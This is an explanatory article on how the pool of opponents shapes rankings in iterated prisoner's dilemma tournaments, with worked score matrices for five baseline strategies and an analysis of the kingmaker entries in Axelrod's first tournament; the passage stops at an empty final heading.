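# How the Opponent Pool Shapes Rankings in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments

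## The game, the tournament and five standard opponents

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players meet many times and remember what happened, so a strategy is a rule for choosing the next move based on the history of play. Since about 1980, researchers have compared strategies in tournaments. They write each strategy as a computer program, have every program play every other, and rank the programs by average score. A program's rank depends on both its own strategy and the pool, which is the full list of tournament entries, including duplicates.

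### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it the prison story and the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who holds two robbery suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences for firearms possession. Staying silent counts as cooperating, because it helps the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

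Tournaments use points in place of prison terms, and more points are better. The usual values are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The literature writes T for the "temptation" of defecting alone (5), R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation (3), P for the "punishment" of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). Two conditions define the game that tournaments use:

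- T > R > P > S
- 2R > T + S

The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player can choose it without knowing anything about the other. Two players who reason this way earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

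The inequality 2R > T + S matters only when the game repeats. Two players could then take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and each would average 2.5 points a round. The inequality ensures that this average is below the 3 points each would get from steady mutual cooperation.

### Why repetition changes the problem

When two players will meet again, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Against an opponent that copies its partner's previous move, a player who defects once during a cooperative run scores 5 points instead of 3. The opponent then defects in the next round, and a player who has already returned to cooperation scores 0. The two rounds bring 5 points in total, where steady cooperation would have brought 6. Defection still scores more in any single round, but it can now lower the player's score in later rounds.

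Defecting lowers a player's later scores only if the opponent reacts to it. Against an opponent that flips a coin every round, the best reply is to defect throughout, which averages 3 points a round, compared with 1.5 for constant cooperation. Another opponent cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Against this opponent, in a long match with no known last round, the best reply is never to defect. A program could try to find out which of the two it faces, but after a trial defection the second opponent would never cooperate again.

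So no strategy can score highest in every group of competitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general argument that unconditional defection is best if all the other strategies ignore history, but unconditional cooperation does better than that if all the others punish a defection permanently. The pool therefore influences rankings even before we consider how the organiser runs the tournament.

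### Axelrod's tournaments and today's software

By the end of the 1970s there were more than a thousand articles on the prisoner's dilemma, but they offered little help to someone who had to play the repeated game well. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, gave this gap as his reason for holding a computer tournament. He recruited mainly game theory experts, from fields including psychology and mathematics. He received fourteen programs and added one that moved at random. Later that year he analysed a second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Its 62 entrants could study the results of the first before designing their programs. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit-For-Tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod wrote at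 the time that a strategy's effectiveness depends on the other strategies it meets as well as on its own features.

The usual tool for such tournaments today is Axelrod-Python, an open-source software library. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* to address the problem of research that others could not repeat. Of the well-known tournaments, only Axelrod's second had its full source code available. The inventors of new strategies also tended to choose the opponents they tested them against, which is a serious fault if the choice of opponents can decide the outcome. The library had about 136 strategies in 2016 and now has 243, according to its documentation (*Welcome to the documentation for the Axelrod Python library*).

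Shared code also specifies exactly which strategy a name refers to. A strategy called Gradual, which answers defections with longer and longer runs of punishment, exists in two published versions that count the opponent's defections differently. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, one of the strategy's inventors pointed this out to the library's maintainers, who now keep both versions under separate names. Two tournaments that both list "Gradual" may therefore have different pools.

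### Matches, scores and rules

A match is a series of consecutive rounds between two players; Axelrod-Python's *Glossary* gives 200 rounds as the default. Over 200 rounds, each player earns 600 points if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect. A player that always defects against a partner that always cooperates earns 1,000 points, and the partner earns none.

In a round-robin tournament every entry plays every other entry, so n entries make n(n − 1)/2 pairings. A pool of five has ten pairings. Axelrod's second tournament had 63 entries, counting the 62 submissions and his random program, which makes 1,953 pairings. Some strategies make random choices, so organisers usually repeat the whole round robin several times to reduce the effect of luck.

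Tournaments differ in whether they count self-play, a match between a strategy and a copy of itself. Axelrod counted these matches, while Axelrod-Python plays them but leaves them out of the totals. In the worked example in Axelrod-Python's *Access tournament results*, a program that always cooperates plays three others for ten rounds each and scores 0 + 30 + 30 = 60 points, excluding the 30 it would have earned against its own copy. Counting self-play adds a match worth 3 points a round for any strategy that cooperates with its copy and 1 point a round for a strategy that always defects.

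Tournaments rank programs by points, usually averaged per opponent and per round, not by matches won. A program can win a match and still score poorly. Over ten rounds, a program that always defects beats Tit-For-Tat by 14 points to 9. It gains 5 points to Tit-For-Tat's 0 in the first round, and both get 1 in each of the other nine. Two copies of Tit-For-Tat draw 30 to 30, so each scores more than twice what the defector scored in winning. Tit-For-Tat never outscores its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it had the highest average score.

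The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a convention. Knight and colleagues wrote in 2016 that any values satisfying the two conditions give similar results. But Kretz, in 2011 work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the relative performance of strategies that react only to the last few moves changed with the payoffs. Comparisons between tournaments are safer when the payoffs match.

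Suppose both players know that a match lasts exactly 200 rounds. Their moves in round 200 cannot affect any later round, so both should defect. Round 199 then cannot influence round 200, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. This argument, known as backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. People do not behave as it predicts. In long matches of known length, they play much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. A program can apply the argument to the final rounds only. BackStabber, an entry in Axelrod-Python's *Strategy index*, defects in the last two rounds whatever has happened before. Against Tit-For-Tat, a defection in the last round gains 2 points because Tit-For-Tat has no chance to retaliate.

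When the length of a match is uncertain, players don't know which round will be the last. If another round follows with constant probability p, a player can expect p/(1 − p) further rounds. Defecting against an opponent that will then defect for good gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. It therefore raises the player's expected score only when the player expects less than one further round, that is, when p is below one half. Axelrod fixed the length of his first tournament at 200 rounds. For the second, he announced a 0.00346 chance of the match ending with each move, which gives a median length of 200 rounds and an expected 288 further rounds at any point in the match.

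Axelrod ran the matches a little differently from how he had announced. He drew five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Axelrod's paper lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), and the fifth must be 156 to give the average of 151 he reported. The entrants didn't know any of these lengths, so they couldn't plan for the last round.

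Noise is a small probability that a chosen move flips, from cooperation to defection or the reverse. In Axelrod-Python's *Include noise* the flip comes after the program has made its choice, and the opponent reacts to the flipped move. One flip is enough to upset two copies of Tit-For-Tat. Here C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and the asterisk marks the flip:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
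|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D |
| Second copy | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

The two copies now take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points a round, until another flip either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a long match with any error rate above zero and below one half, each averages 2.25 points a round, which is the mean of the four payoffs and what each would earn if both chose at random.

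### The five baselines

Five simple rules turn up again and again as standard opponents. The quick-start example for Axelrod-Python is a tournament of exactly these five. Papers and software use different names for them:

| Baseline | Rule | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperates every round | Cooperator, ALLC |
| Always Defect | Defects every round | Defector, ALLD |
| Tit-For-Tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous move | TFT |
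| Grudger | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match | Grim, Friedman |
| Random | Cooperates or defects with probability one half each round | RANDOM |

Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random pay no attention to the opponent. Tit-For-Tat needs to remember a single move. Grudger needs to know only whether the opponent has ever defected, and its decision rule in the library comes to little more than a check for that. The difference between Tit-For-Tat and Grudger appears when both face the same fixed series of moves, with defections in rounds 3 and 6:

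| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Tit-For-Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Grudger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

Tit-For-Tat responds to each defection by defecting once and then cooperating again, and both sides end with 22 points. Grudger keeps defecting after the opponent's first defection. It scores 27 points to the opponent's 12, but only because this opponent follows a script and goes on cooperating when punished. If the opponent switched to permanent defection after round 4, Grudger would score only 1 point in each remaining round.

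Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. Always Cooperate, Tit-For-Tat and Grudger are nice. Always Defect is not, and neither is Random, which eventually defects without provocation. The term describes only who defects first, so it applies even to Grudger, the least forgiving of the five. Without noise, two nice strategies cooperate in every round and score 600 points each in a 200-round match. The moves and scores of such a match don't show how either strategy would have responded to a defection.

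## How match scores and the entry list produce a ranking

A strategy's place in a round robin depends on how many points it earns against each opponent and on how many copies of each opponent the pool contains. The points go into a score matrix, which has one row for each strategy and one column for each opponent. Write M(i, k) for the points that strategy i earns in a match against strategy k, n(k) for the number of entries that play strategy k, and N for the total number of entries. When self-play counts, strategy i's tournament score is

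S(i) = [n(1) × M(i, 1) + n(2) × M(i, 2) + …] / N

The score is therefore the average of row i, weighted by each opponent's share of the pool. These weights stay fixed throughout the tournament, unlike in simulations where successful strategies multiply.

Two strategies in the same pool have the same divisor N, so only their totals matter when we compare them. Strategy i outranks strategy j exactly when

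n(1) × [M(i, 1) − M(j, 1)] + n(2) × [M(i, 2) − M(j, 2)] + … > 0

Each copy of an opponent shifts the gap between two strategies' total scores by the difference in what they earn against it, which is 300 points if one earns 300 more than the other and zero if they earn the same.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod writes V(A|B) for the expected score of strategy A against strategy B. A player aims for the highest average V(A|B) over all the opponents B they will meet. The useful comparison is therefore with V(A′|B), the score another strategy A′ would have earned against the same opponent, which is found by reading down a column of the score matrix. People often compare V(A|B) with their opponent's score, V(B|A), instead.

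### Expected scores for the five baselines

The matrix below gives each baseline's expected score over 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs and no noise. The matrix and the pool results based on it are original calculations from the payoffs and the rules, not figures from a published tournament.

| Score of ↓ against → | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
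| **Always Cooperate** | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| **Always Defect** | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 600 |
| **Tit-For-Tat** | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 449.25 |
| **Grudger** | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 597 |
| **Random** | 800 | 100 | 451.75 | 107 | 450 |

Matches that don't involve Random can be scored by counting. The three nice baselines each earn 600 points in every match among themselves. Against Tit-For-Tat or Grudger, Always Defect earns 5 points in round 1 and 1 point in each of the other 199 rounds, for a total of 204. Its opponent earns 0 in round 1 and a total of 199 over the remaining rounds.

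Against Random, cooperating averages 1.5 points a round and defecting averages 3, so over 200 rounds Always Cooperate has an expected score of 300 and Always Defect 600. Tit-For-Tat cooperates in round 1 and earns 1.5 points on average. From round 2 onwards it copies Random's previous move, which is independent of Random's next one, so all four combinations of moves are equally likely and the average is 2.25 points a round. Tit-For-Tat's expected score is therefore 1.5 + 199 × 2.25 = 449.25.

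Against Random, Grudger always cooperates in round 1, then cooperates in round 2 with probability 1/2, in round 3 with probability 1/4, and so on, for an average of two cooperative rounds. It scores 1.5 points less on average in each of these rounds than it would by defecting, so its expected score is 600 − 2 × 1.5 = 597. Random averages 4 points a round against a cooperating opponent and 0.5 against a defecting one, so its expected score against Grudger is 200 × 0.5 + 2 × 3.5 = 107.

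Four scores from Axelrod's first tournament, which used the same payoffs and 200-round matches, are within ten points of these expected values. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the tournament's full score matrix. Tit-For-Tat earned 441 points against Random, which earned 442. Grudger, listed as Friedman, earned 598 against Random, which earned 108.

### Six pools

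The table below applies the formula to six pools. The top row has one entry of each baseline and counts self-play. Each of the other rows changes one thing about that pool. Scores are averages per match, with the highest in bold.

| Pool | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 420.0 | 441.6 | 489.7 | **519.2** | 381.8 |
| Self-play left out | 375.0 | **502.0** | 462.1 | 499.0 | 364.7 |
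| Random removed | 450.0 | 402.0 | **499.75** | **499.75** | – |
| A second Always Cooperate added | 450.0 | **534.7** | 508.0 | 532.7 | 451.5 |
| One Suspicious Tit-For-Tat added | 449.5 | 401.3 | **491.4** | 466.5 | 392.8 |
| Four Suspicious Tit-For-Tats added | **498.7** | 334.2 | 494.3 | 378.7 | 411.3 |

Suspicious Tit-For-Tat plays like Tit-For-Tat but defects on the first move. It finishes last in both pools that include it, scoring 359.3 points when the pool has one copy and 306.2 when it has four.

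With one of each baseline in the pool, Grudger wins with an average of (600 + 199 + 600 + 600 + 597) / 5 = 519.2 points. Its lead over Tit-For-Tat comes entirely from the match against Random, where it scores 147.75 more points, or about 30 when averaged over five matches. The two earn the same against the other four opponents. Always Defect has the highest single score in the matrix, 1,000 points against Always Cooperate, but it earns only 204 against each of Tit-For-Tat and Grudger and finishes third.

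Grudger did better than Tit-For-Tat only against Random, the last-placed entry, so the two tie if Random withdraws. Always Cooperate and Always Defect also change places. Always Defect had been ahead only because it scored 600 points against Random, while Always Cooperate scored 300.

### Counting or leaving out self-play

Always Defect wins the five-baseline pool if the organiser leaves out self-play. The other matches are the same as before, but each entry's average no longer includes its score against its own copy. The new average is

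S(i) + [S(i) − M(i, i)] / (N − 1)

Excluding each strategy's match against its own copy raises Always Defect's average from 441.6 to 502, because it scored only 200 in that match. The same change lowers Grudger's average from 519.2 to 499, because Grudger scored 600 against its copy.

Axelrod-Python's quick-start tournament has the same five entries and leaves out self-play. It prints the order that the calculation predicts: Always Defect, Grudger, Tit-For-Tat, Always Cooperate, Random. But Always Defect would finish ahead of Grudger in only about six runs out of ten. Its expected lead is 12 points in total over four matches, and luck in the matches against Random gives the difference between their totals a standard deviation of about 40 points.

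Without Random, the results don't depend on chance, so the effect of self-play is easy to check. In the library's tutorial, *Creating and running a simple tournament*, the other four baselines compete and Always Defect ranks first. In a ten-round version in Axelrod-Python's documentation, Always Defect scores 78 points, Tit-For-Tat and Grudger score 69 each, and Always Cooperate scores 60. Counting self-play would add 10 points for Always Defect and 30 for each of the others, making the totals 88, 99, 99 and 90. Always Defect would drop from first place to last.

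The size of the pool also matters when self-play doesn't count. Suppose each baseline is entered twice. Each entry still skips the match with itself, but it now plays its copy. Grudger wins this pool with 510.2 points, and Always Defect drops to third with 468.4. When self-play does count, doubling every entry leaves the averages unchanged, because only the proportions of the pool matter.

Self-play usually makes little difference in a large pool, because the formula divides the change by N − 1. It doesn't change the order of two strategies that score the same against their own copies, as any two nice strategies do without noise. Knight and colleagues scored their reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries, with and without self-play, and Tit-For-Tat came first either way.

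### Duplicate entries

Adding a second Always Cooperate to the five baselines has almost the same effect as leaving out self-play. Always Defect scores 1,000 points against the added entry and Grudger scores 600, so Always Defect moves from 388 points behind Grudger in total score to 12 ahead. Random also overtakes Always Cooperate, by 451.5 to 450, because it earns 800 points from each Always Cooperate entry, while Always Cooperate earns 600 from its own copy. Adding a copy of a strategy can therefore lower that strategy's rank.

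The differences between the rows for Always Defect and Grudger give a general condition. Let a, d, t, g and r be the numbers of Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-For-Tat, Grudger and Random entries. With self-play counted, Always Defect outranks Grudger when

400a + d + 3r > 396(t + g)

Each Always Cooperate entry gives Always Defect a 400-point advantage over Grudger. Each Tit-For-Tat or Grudger entry gives Grudger a 396-point advantage, because Grudger scores 600 points against it and Always Defect scores 204. The other two baselines hardly affect this pair, and offsetting one Tit-For-Tat entry would take 132 Random entries. So Always Defect ranks above Grudger whenever there are at least as many Always Cooperate entries as Tit-For-Tat and Grudger entries combined.

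Leaving out self-play adds 400 to the left-hand side, because Grudger no longer gets 600 points from playing itself and Always Defect no longer gets 200. Adding one more Always Cooperate entry has exactly the same effect for this pair, which is why Always Defect leads by 12 points in total in both pools.

The numbers in the condition also depend on match length. For matches of m rounds, 400 becomes 2m and 396 becomes 2m − 4. In ten-round matches they are 20 and 16, so four Always Cooperate entries offset five entries of Tit-For-Tat or Grudger. Shorter matches favour Always Defect because the 5 points it scores in the first round are a larger part of the total.

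A duplicate entry would also have changed the winner of Axelrod's first tournament. In the matrix that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Tit-For-Tat scored 7,568 points in total, and the runner-up, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, scored 7,507. But against Random, Tit-For-Tat earned 441 points and the runner-up earned 573. If Axelrod had entered Random twice and the second copy had produced similar scores, the runner-up would have won by about 71 points.

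*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses the same problem in machine learning, where researchers average a system's results over many tasks or rate it by its wins against other systems. A system's Elo rating, which is also used in chess, rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. Exact copies are easy to spot, but two opponents can look different and still test the same ability. For example, Always Cooperate, Tit-For-Tat and Grudger all play identically against a nice strategy.

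Balduzzi and colleagues propose that adding a redundant copy of a system should not change the ratings. Their method, Nash averaging, takes its weights from the equilibrium of a second game, in which two players each choose a system to compete for them. Copies of a system then share the weight that the original would have had. This works for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first rating that copies do not affect in games with any number of players whose interests can partly coincide.

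Whether a tournament should ignore copies depends on what its pool is meant to represent. If two entrants happened to submit the same program, counting both unfairly helps strategies that score well against it and hurts those that score badly. But if the pool is meant to resemble the opponents a player will really meet, a common strategy should count for more than a rare one. Axelrod's aim of a high average over all the opponents a player will meet requires weighting strategies by how common they are, so the organiser must know how common each kind of opponent is.

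### When no number of copies can change the order

Grudger earns as much as Tit-For-Tat against four of the five baselines and 147.75 points more against Random. Tit-For-Tat therefore cannot finish ahead of Grudger, however many of each baseline are entered, and the two tie only when Random is absent. In game theory terms, Grudger's row weakly dominates Tit-For-Tat's. Grudger's row also weakly dominates Always Cooperate's, with 199 points more against Always Defect and 297 more against Random.

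In a pool of these five baselines, only Always Defect or Random can finish above Grudger, and Random can finish first. In a pool with fifteen copies each of Always Cooperate and Tit-For-Tat and one each of the other three, counting self-play, Random averages 588.9 points, Grudger 587.8, Tit-For-Tat 583.3, Always Defect 577.7 and Always Cooperate 572.7. Random scores 800 points against each Always Cooperate, compared with Grudger's 600, and 451.75 against each Tit-For-Tat, compared with Always Defect's 204.

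To put Tit-For-Tat above Grudger, the organiser has to add a new kind of opponent. Suspicious Tit-For-Tat is one. The baselines earn these scores against it:

| Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 597 | 200 | 500 | 203 | 448.25 |

Suspicious Tit-For-Tat defects once and then copies its opponent, so the scores depend on how the opponent responds to that first defection. Always Cooperate keeps cooperating, so it earns nothing in round 1 and 3 points in each of the remaining 199 rounds. Tit-For-Tat defects in round 2, while Suspicious Tit-For-Tat cooperates. The two take turns defecting for the rest of the match and each average 2.5 points a round. Grudger earns nothing in round 1 and 5 points in round 2. Both players defect from round 3 on, so Grudger earns 1 point in each of the remaining 198 rounds.

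Tit-For-Tat scores 297 points more than Grudger against Suspicious Tit-For-Tat, about twice the amount by which it trails Grudger against Random, so adding one Suspicious Tit-For-Tat makes Tit-For-Tat the winner. Each copy of Suspicious Tit-For-Tat also gains Always Cooperate 97 points on Tit-For-Tat. Always Cooperate starts 348.25 points behind, so the fourth copy puts it in first place. Grudger, which won the original pool, then finishes fourth, behind Random. Suspicious Tit-For-Tat is last throughout. It is an example of what Axelrod called a kingmaker, an entry that scores poorly but largely determines the order of the leaders.

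The same thing happened to Grudger in Axelrod's first tournament, where it finished seventh and Tit-For-Tat won. In the matrix that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, the two have identical scores against all eight nice entries. Grudger scored 157 points more than Tit-For-Tat against Random and 130 more against one other entry. Tit-For-Tat scored 753 more in total against the remaining five, with 680 of those points coming from two opponents. Tit-For-Tat's net lead is 466 points, or 31 for each of the fifteen opponents. A test against only the five baselines would have ranked Grudger above Tit-For-Tat.

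### Why no rule is best against every opponent

The first proposition in Axelrod's book concerns w, the value of a point on the next move relative to a point on the current one. This value is below 1 because players may care less about later points and may not meet again. If w is high enough, meaning that the future matters enough, the best strategy depends on the strategy the other player uses, so no strategy's row dominates every other possible row. A strategy with such a row would finish first or tie for first in any pool.

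The proof needs only two opponents. Against Always Defect, the best reply is to defect on every move, including the first. The other opponent is Grudger, which Axelrod describes as a strategy of "permanent retaliation". Never defecting against Grudger is worth R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w), and defecting at once is worth at most T + wP/(1 − w). Never defecting is better when

R/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w)

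which simplifies to w > (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs this is the same threshold of one half that applies to the probability of another round. Postponing the defection doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison whenever it comes.

Above that threshold, the best reply to Always Defect starts with defection and the best reply to Grudger starts with cooperation. A strategy has no history to use on the first move, so it must treat both opponents the same way and cannot play the best reply to both.

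Planning for the worst case doesn't solve the problem either. Axelrod contrasts the game with chess, where the players' interests are completely opposed, so a player can safely assume the opponent will make the most damaging move. In the matrix of baselines, Always Defect has the best worst case, earning at least 200 points against any opponent, compared with at least 199 for Tit-For-Tat and Grudger, 100 for Random and 0 for Always Cooperate. It still finishes third in the pool with one of each strategy, because it gives up hundreds of points against opponents that would have cooperated with it.

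Some wrong opening moves lose far more points than others. Over 200 rounds, opening with cooperation against Always Defect need lose only 1 point, while opening with defection against Grudger loses at least 396, because the player can then score at most 204 points instead of 600. If these were the only possible opponents, cooperating first would be an easy choice in most pools. Always Cooperate makes the choice harder, because a player scores 1,000 points against it by always defecting and 600 by never defecting, but cannot tell it from Grudger until someone defects. A player who defects to find out can gain up to 400 points if the opponent is Always Cooperate and lose about as much if it is Grudger, so the test is worthwhile only in pools where Always Cooperate is common enough.

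## Opponents that decide the order of the leaders

In Axelrod's first tournament, two programs that finished in the lower half largely determined which of the leaders won. The fourteen submitted programs and Random played a round robin with matches of 200 rounds. Each program also played itself, which made 120 pairings, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. Tit-For-Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match.

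Nice programs took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504. The best of the other seven averaged 401. Axelrod relaxed his definition slightly here, counting a program as nice if it was not the first to defect before the last few rounds. Two of the eight, one by Tideman and Chieruzzi and one by Stein and Rapoport, defect in rounds 199 and 200. Against a copy of itself, each earns 198 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 596 points.

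Every match between two nice programs gave each side between 594 and 602 points. Each nice program's total over its eight such matches was between 4,789 and 4,794 points, so the order of the top eight depended almost entirely on their scores against the other seven programs.

The seven entries that were not nice scored reasonably well against one another. Two of them, Downing and Graaskamp (named after their authors), earned totals of 3,067 and 3,007 points from this group, compared with 2,778 for Tit-For-Tat. But Graaskamp averaged 376 points against the nice entries, which averaged about 599 against each other. With eight nice programs in a pool of fifteen, that difference was enough to put all eight ahead of the other seven.

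### Downing and Graaskamp

Downing and Graaskamp finished tenth and ninth, but Axelrod called them kingmakers. The nice entries' scores varied far more against these two than against any other opponent. The figures below come from the score matrix that Rapoport and colleagues reprint. It uses the label "GR" for both Graaskamp and Grofman, the nice program that finished fourth.

| Entry | Average | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Against Random |
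|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-For-Tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 601 | 310 | 573 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 158 | 433 | 464 |
| Grofman | 482 | 309 | 376 | 507 |
| Shubik | 481 | 271 | 348 | 543 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 200 | 319 | 592 |
| Grudger | 473 | 207 | 307 | 598 |
| Davis | 472 | 194 | 307 | 598 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 32 | 443 | 290 | 157 |

Against each of the four opponents not shown, the nice programs' scores differ by at most 161 points. Only Tit-For-Tat did well against both kingmakers.

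Downing tries to work out whether its opponent reacts to what it does. It estimates two probabilities: α, the chance that the opponent cooperates after Downing cooperates, and β, the chance that the opponent cooperates after Downing defects. In the reconstruction in the Axelrod library, another name for Axelrod-Python, it then compares two expected payoffs per round:

- always cooperating: 3α + 0 × (1 − α) = 3α
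- always defecting: 5β + 1 × (1 − β) = 1 + 4β

Both probabilities start at one half, which amounts to assuming that the opponent doesn't react at all. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 points and defecting 3, so Downing defects in the first two rounds. What happens next depends on the opponent's response. Against Tit-For-Tat, the reconstructed match begins like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
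| Downing | D | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-For-Tat | C | D | D | C | C |

Tit-For-Tat answers both defections with defections, so β falls to 0 and defecting is worth only 1 point. The library treats the opponent's opening cooperation as a response to an imaginary earlier cooperation, which sets α at 1 in round 3. Downing then cooperates in round 3, and Tit-For-Tat returns the cooperation one round later. From then on, cooperating always has the higher expected payoff. Each side earns 6 points in the first three rounds and 591 in the other 197, for a total of 597, the same score both programs got in 1980.

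Grudger also punishes Downing's first defection, but never cooperates again. When Downing tries cooperating, Grudger still defects, so α falls and cooperating stops being worthwhile. Grudger won their 1980 match 207 to 202, which means that Downing cooperated exactly twice after its opening defection and that the two programs otherwise defected to the end.

Nydegger had the opposite problem. It scored 158 points against Downing, fewer than the 200 it would have earned from constant mutual defection, so it must have cooperated in at least 42 rounds in which Downing defected. An opponent that often cooperates after a defection raises β. Once β reaches one half, defecting is worth at least 3 points, and no value of α can make cooperation look better. To do well against Downing, a program had to be quick both to punish its defections and to reward its cooperation.

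Graaskamp follows a fixed schedule before it decides how to treat its opponent:

1. It plays Tit-For-Tat for 50 rounds.
2. It defects in round 51.
3. It plays Tit-For-Tat for five more rounds.
4. It then checks what kind of opponent it has. If the opponent seems random, it defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent is Tit-For-Tat, its own copy or a program called Analogy, it plays Tit-For-Tat. Against any other opponent, it defects without provocation every 5 to 15 rounds.

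Tit-For-Tat did well against Graaskamp partly because Graaskamp tested specifically for it. Tit-For-Tat had come second in a preliminary tournament, and most entrants had read a description of that tournament before writing their programs. Tit-For-Tat and Graaskamp each scored 597, which fits the schedule: 150 points from the first 50 rounds, 15 from six rounds in which they took turns defecting, and 432 from 144 rounds of cooperation.

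Most of the other nice programs lost many more points because of how they responded to Graaskamp's defections. Grudger defected from round 52 onwards and earned 307 points, 147 of them from mutual defection at one point per round. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, which had scored even better than Tit-For-Tat against Downing, earned only 310 points against Graaskamp.

### Removing opponents from the matrix

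A match involves only two programs, so removing an entry doesn't change the scores of matches between the others. The averages below were calculated for this report from the reprinted matrix, and the highest in each column is in bold.

| Entry | Full pool | Without Downing | Without Graaskamp | Without both | Without Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-For-Tat | **504.5** | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 | **509.1** |
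| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 493.3 | **514.1** | 507.4 | 495.3 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | **509.3** | 489.6 | **515.2** | 487.4 |
| Grofman | 482.5 | 494.9 | 490.1 | 504.0 | 480.7 |
| Shubik | 480.7 | 495.7 | 490.2 | 507.1 | 476.3 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 497.6 | 489.1 | 511.3 | 469.6 |
| Grudger | 473.5 | 492.5 | 485.4 | 506.8 | 464.6 |
| Davis | 471.8 | 491.6 | 483.6 | 505.8 | 462.8 |

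Removing Downing eliminates Nydegger's one very bad result, and Nydegger then wins the tournament by 11 points a match. Removing Graaskamp instead makes Tideman and Chieruzzi's program the winner by 16 points a match. With both kingmakers removed, Tit-For-Tat drops to eighth of thirteen, behind every other nice entry. It earned fewer points than any other nice entry from the five remaining opponents that were not nice.

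Removing Random increases Tit-For-Tat's lead from 4 points to about 14, because Tit-For-Tat scored worse against Random than any other nice program did. Downing and Graaskamp are the only opponents whose individual removal would have dropped Tit-For-Tat from first place.

With this set of entries, removing either kingmaker or both changes the order among the eight nice programs, but all eight still rank above the others in every column.

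### Programs that would have won

Adding a program could also have changed the winner. Axelrod tested some extra rules against the fifteen entries and found three that would have beaten Tit-For-Tat:

| Rule | How it differs | Average against the fifteen entries |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Downing | Starts by assuming that the opponent reacts to its moves | 542 |
| Tit-For-Two-Tats | Defects only after two defections in a row | 532 |
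| Look Ahead | Uses methods inspired by chess programs | 520 |

Entrants had easy access to two of these. Tit-For-Two-Tats was the sample submission that Axelrod sent to prospective contestants, so any of them could have won by entering it. Look Ahead had won the preliminary tournament.

All three averages would still exceed Tit-For-Tat's if it had also played the new opponent. Two players can score at most 1,200 points between them in a 200-round match, and Tit-For-Tat never outscores its opponent, so it can earn at most 600. Even 600 more points would have raised its average only to 510.5, which is below the lowest of the three.

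Downing's two opening defections lowered its average score to 391 points, about 150 below the revised version's. The revised version would also no longer decide the order of the nice programs. It cooperates from the start with any nice opponent, so all of them would earn about 600 points from it. If Downing had entered this version, the order among the nice programs would have been close to the one in the "Without Downing" column, with Nydegger ahead of Tit-For-Tat. Changing one program's starting assumptions would have changed both the winner and the order of the programs behind it.

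### Rerunning the tournament

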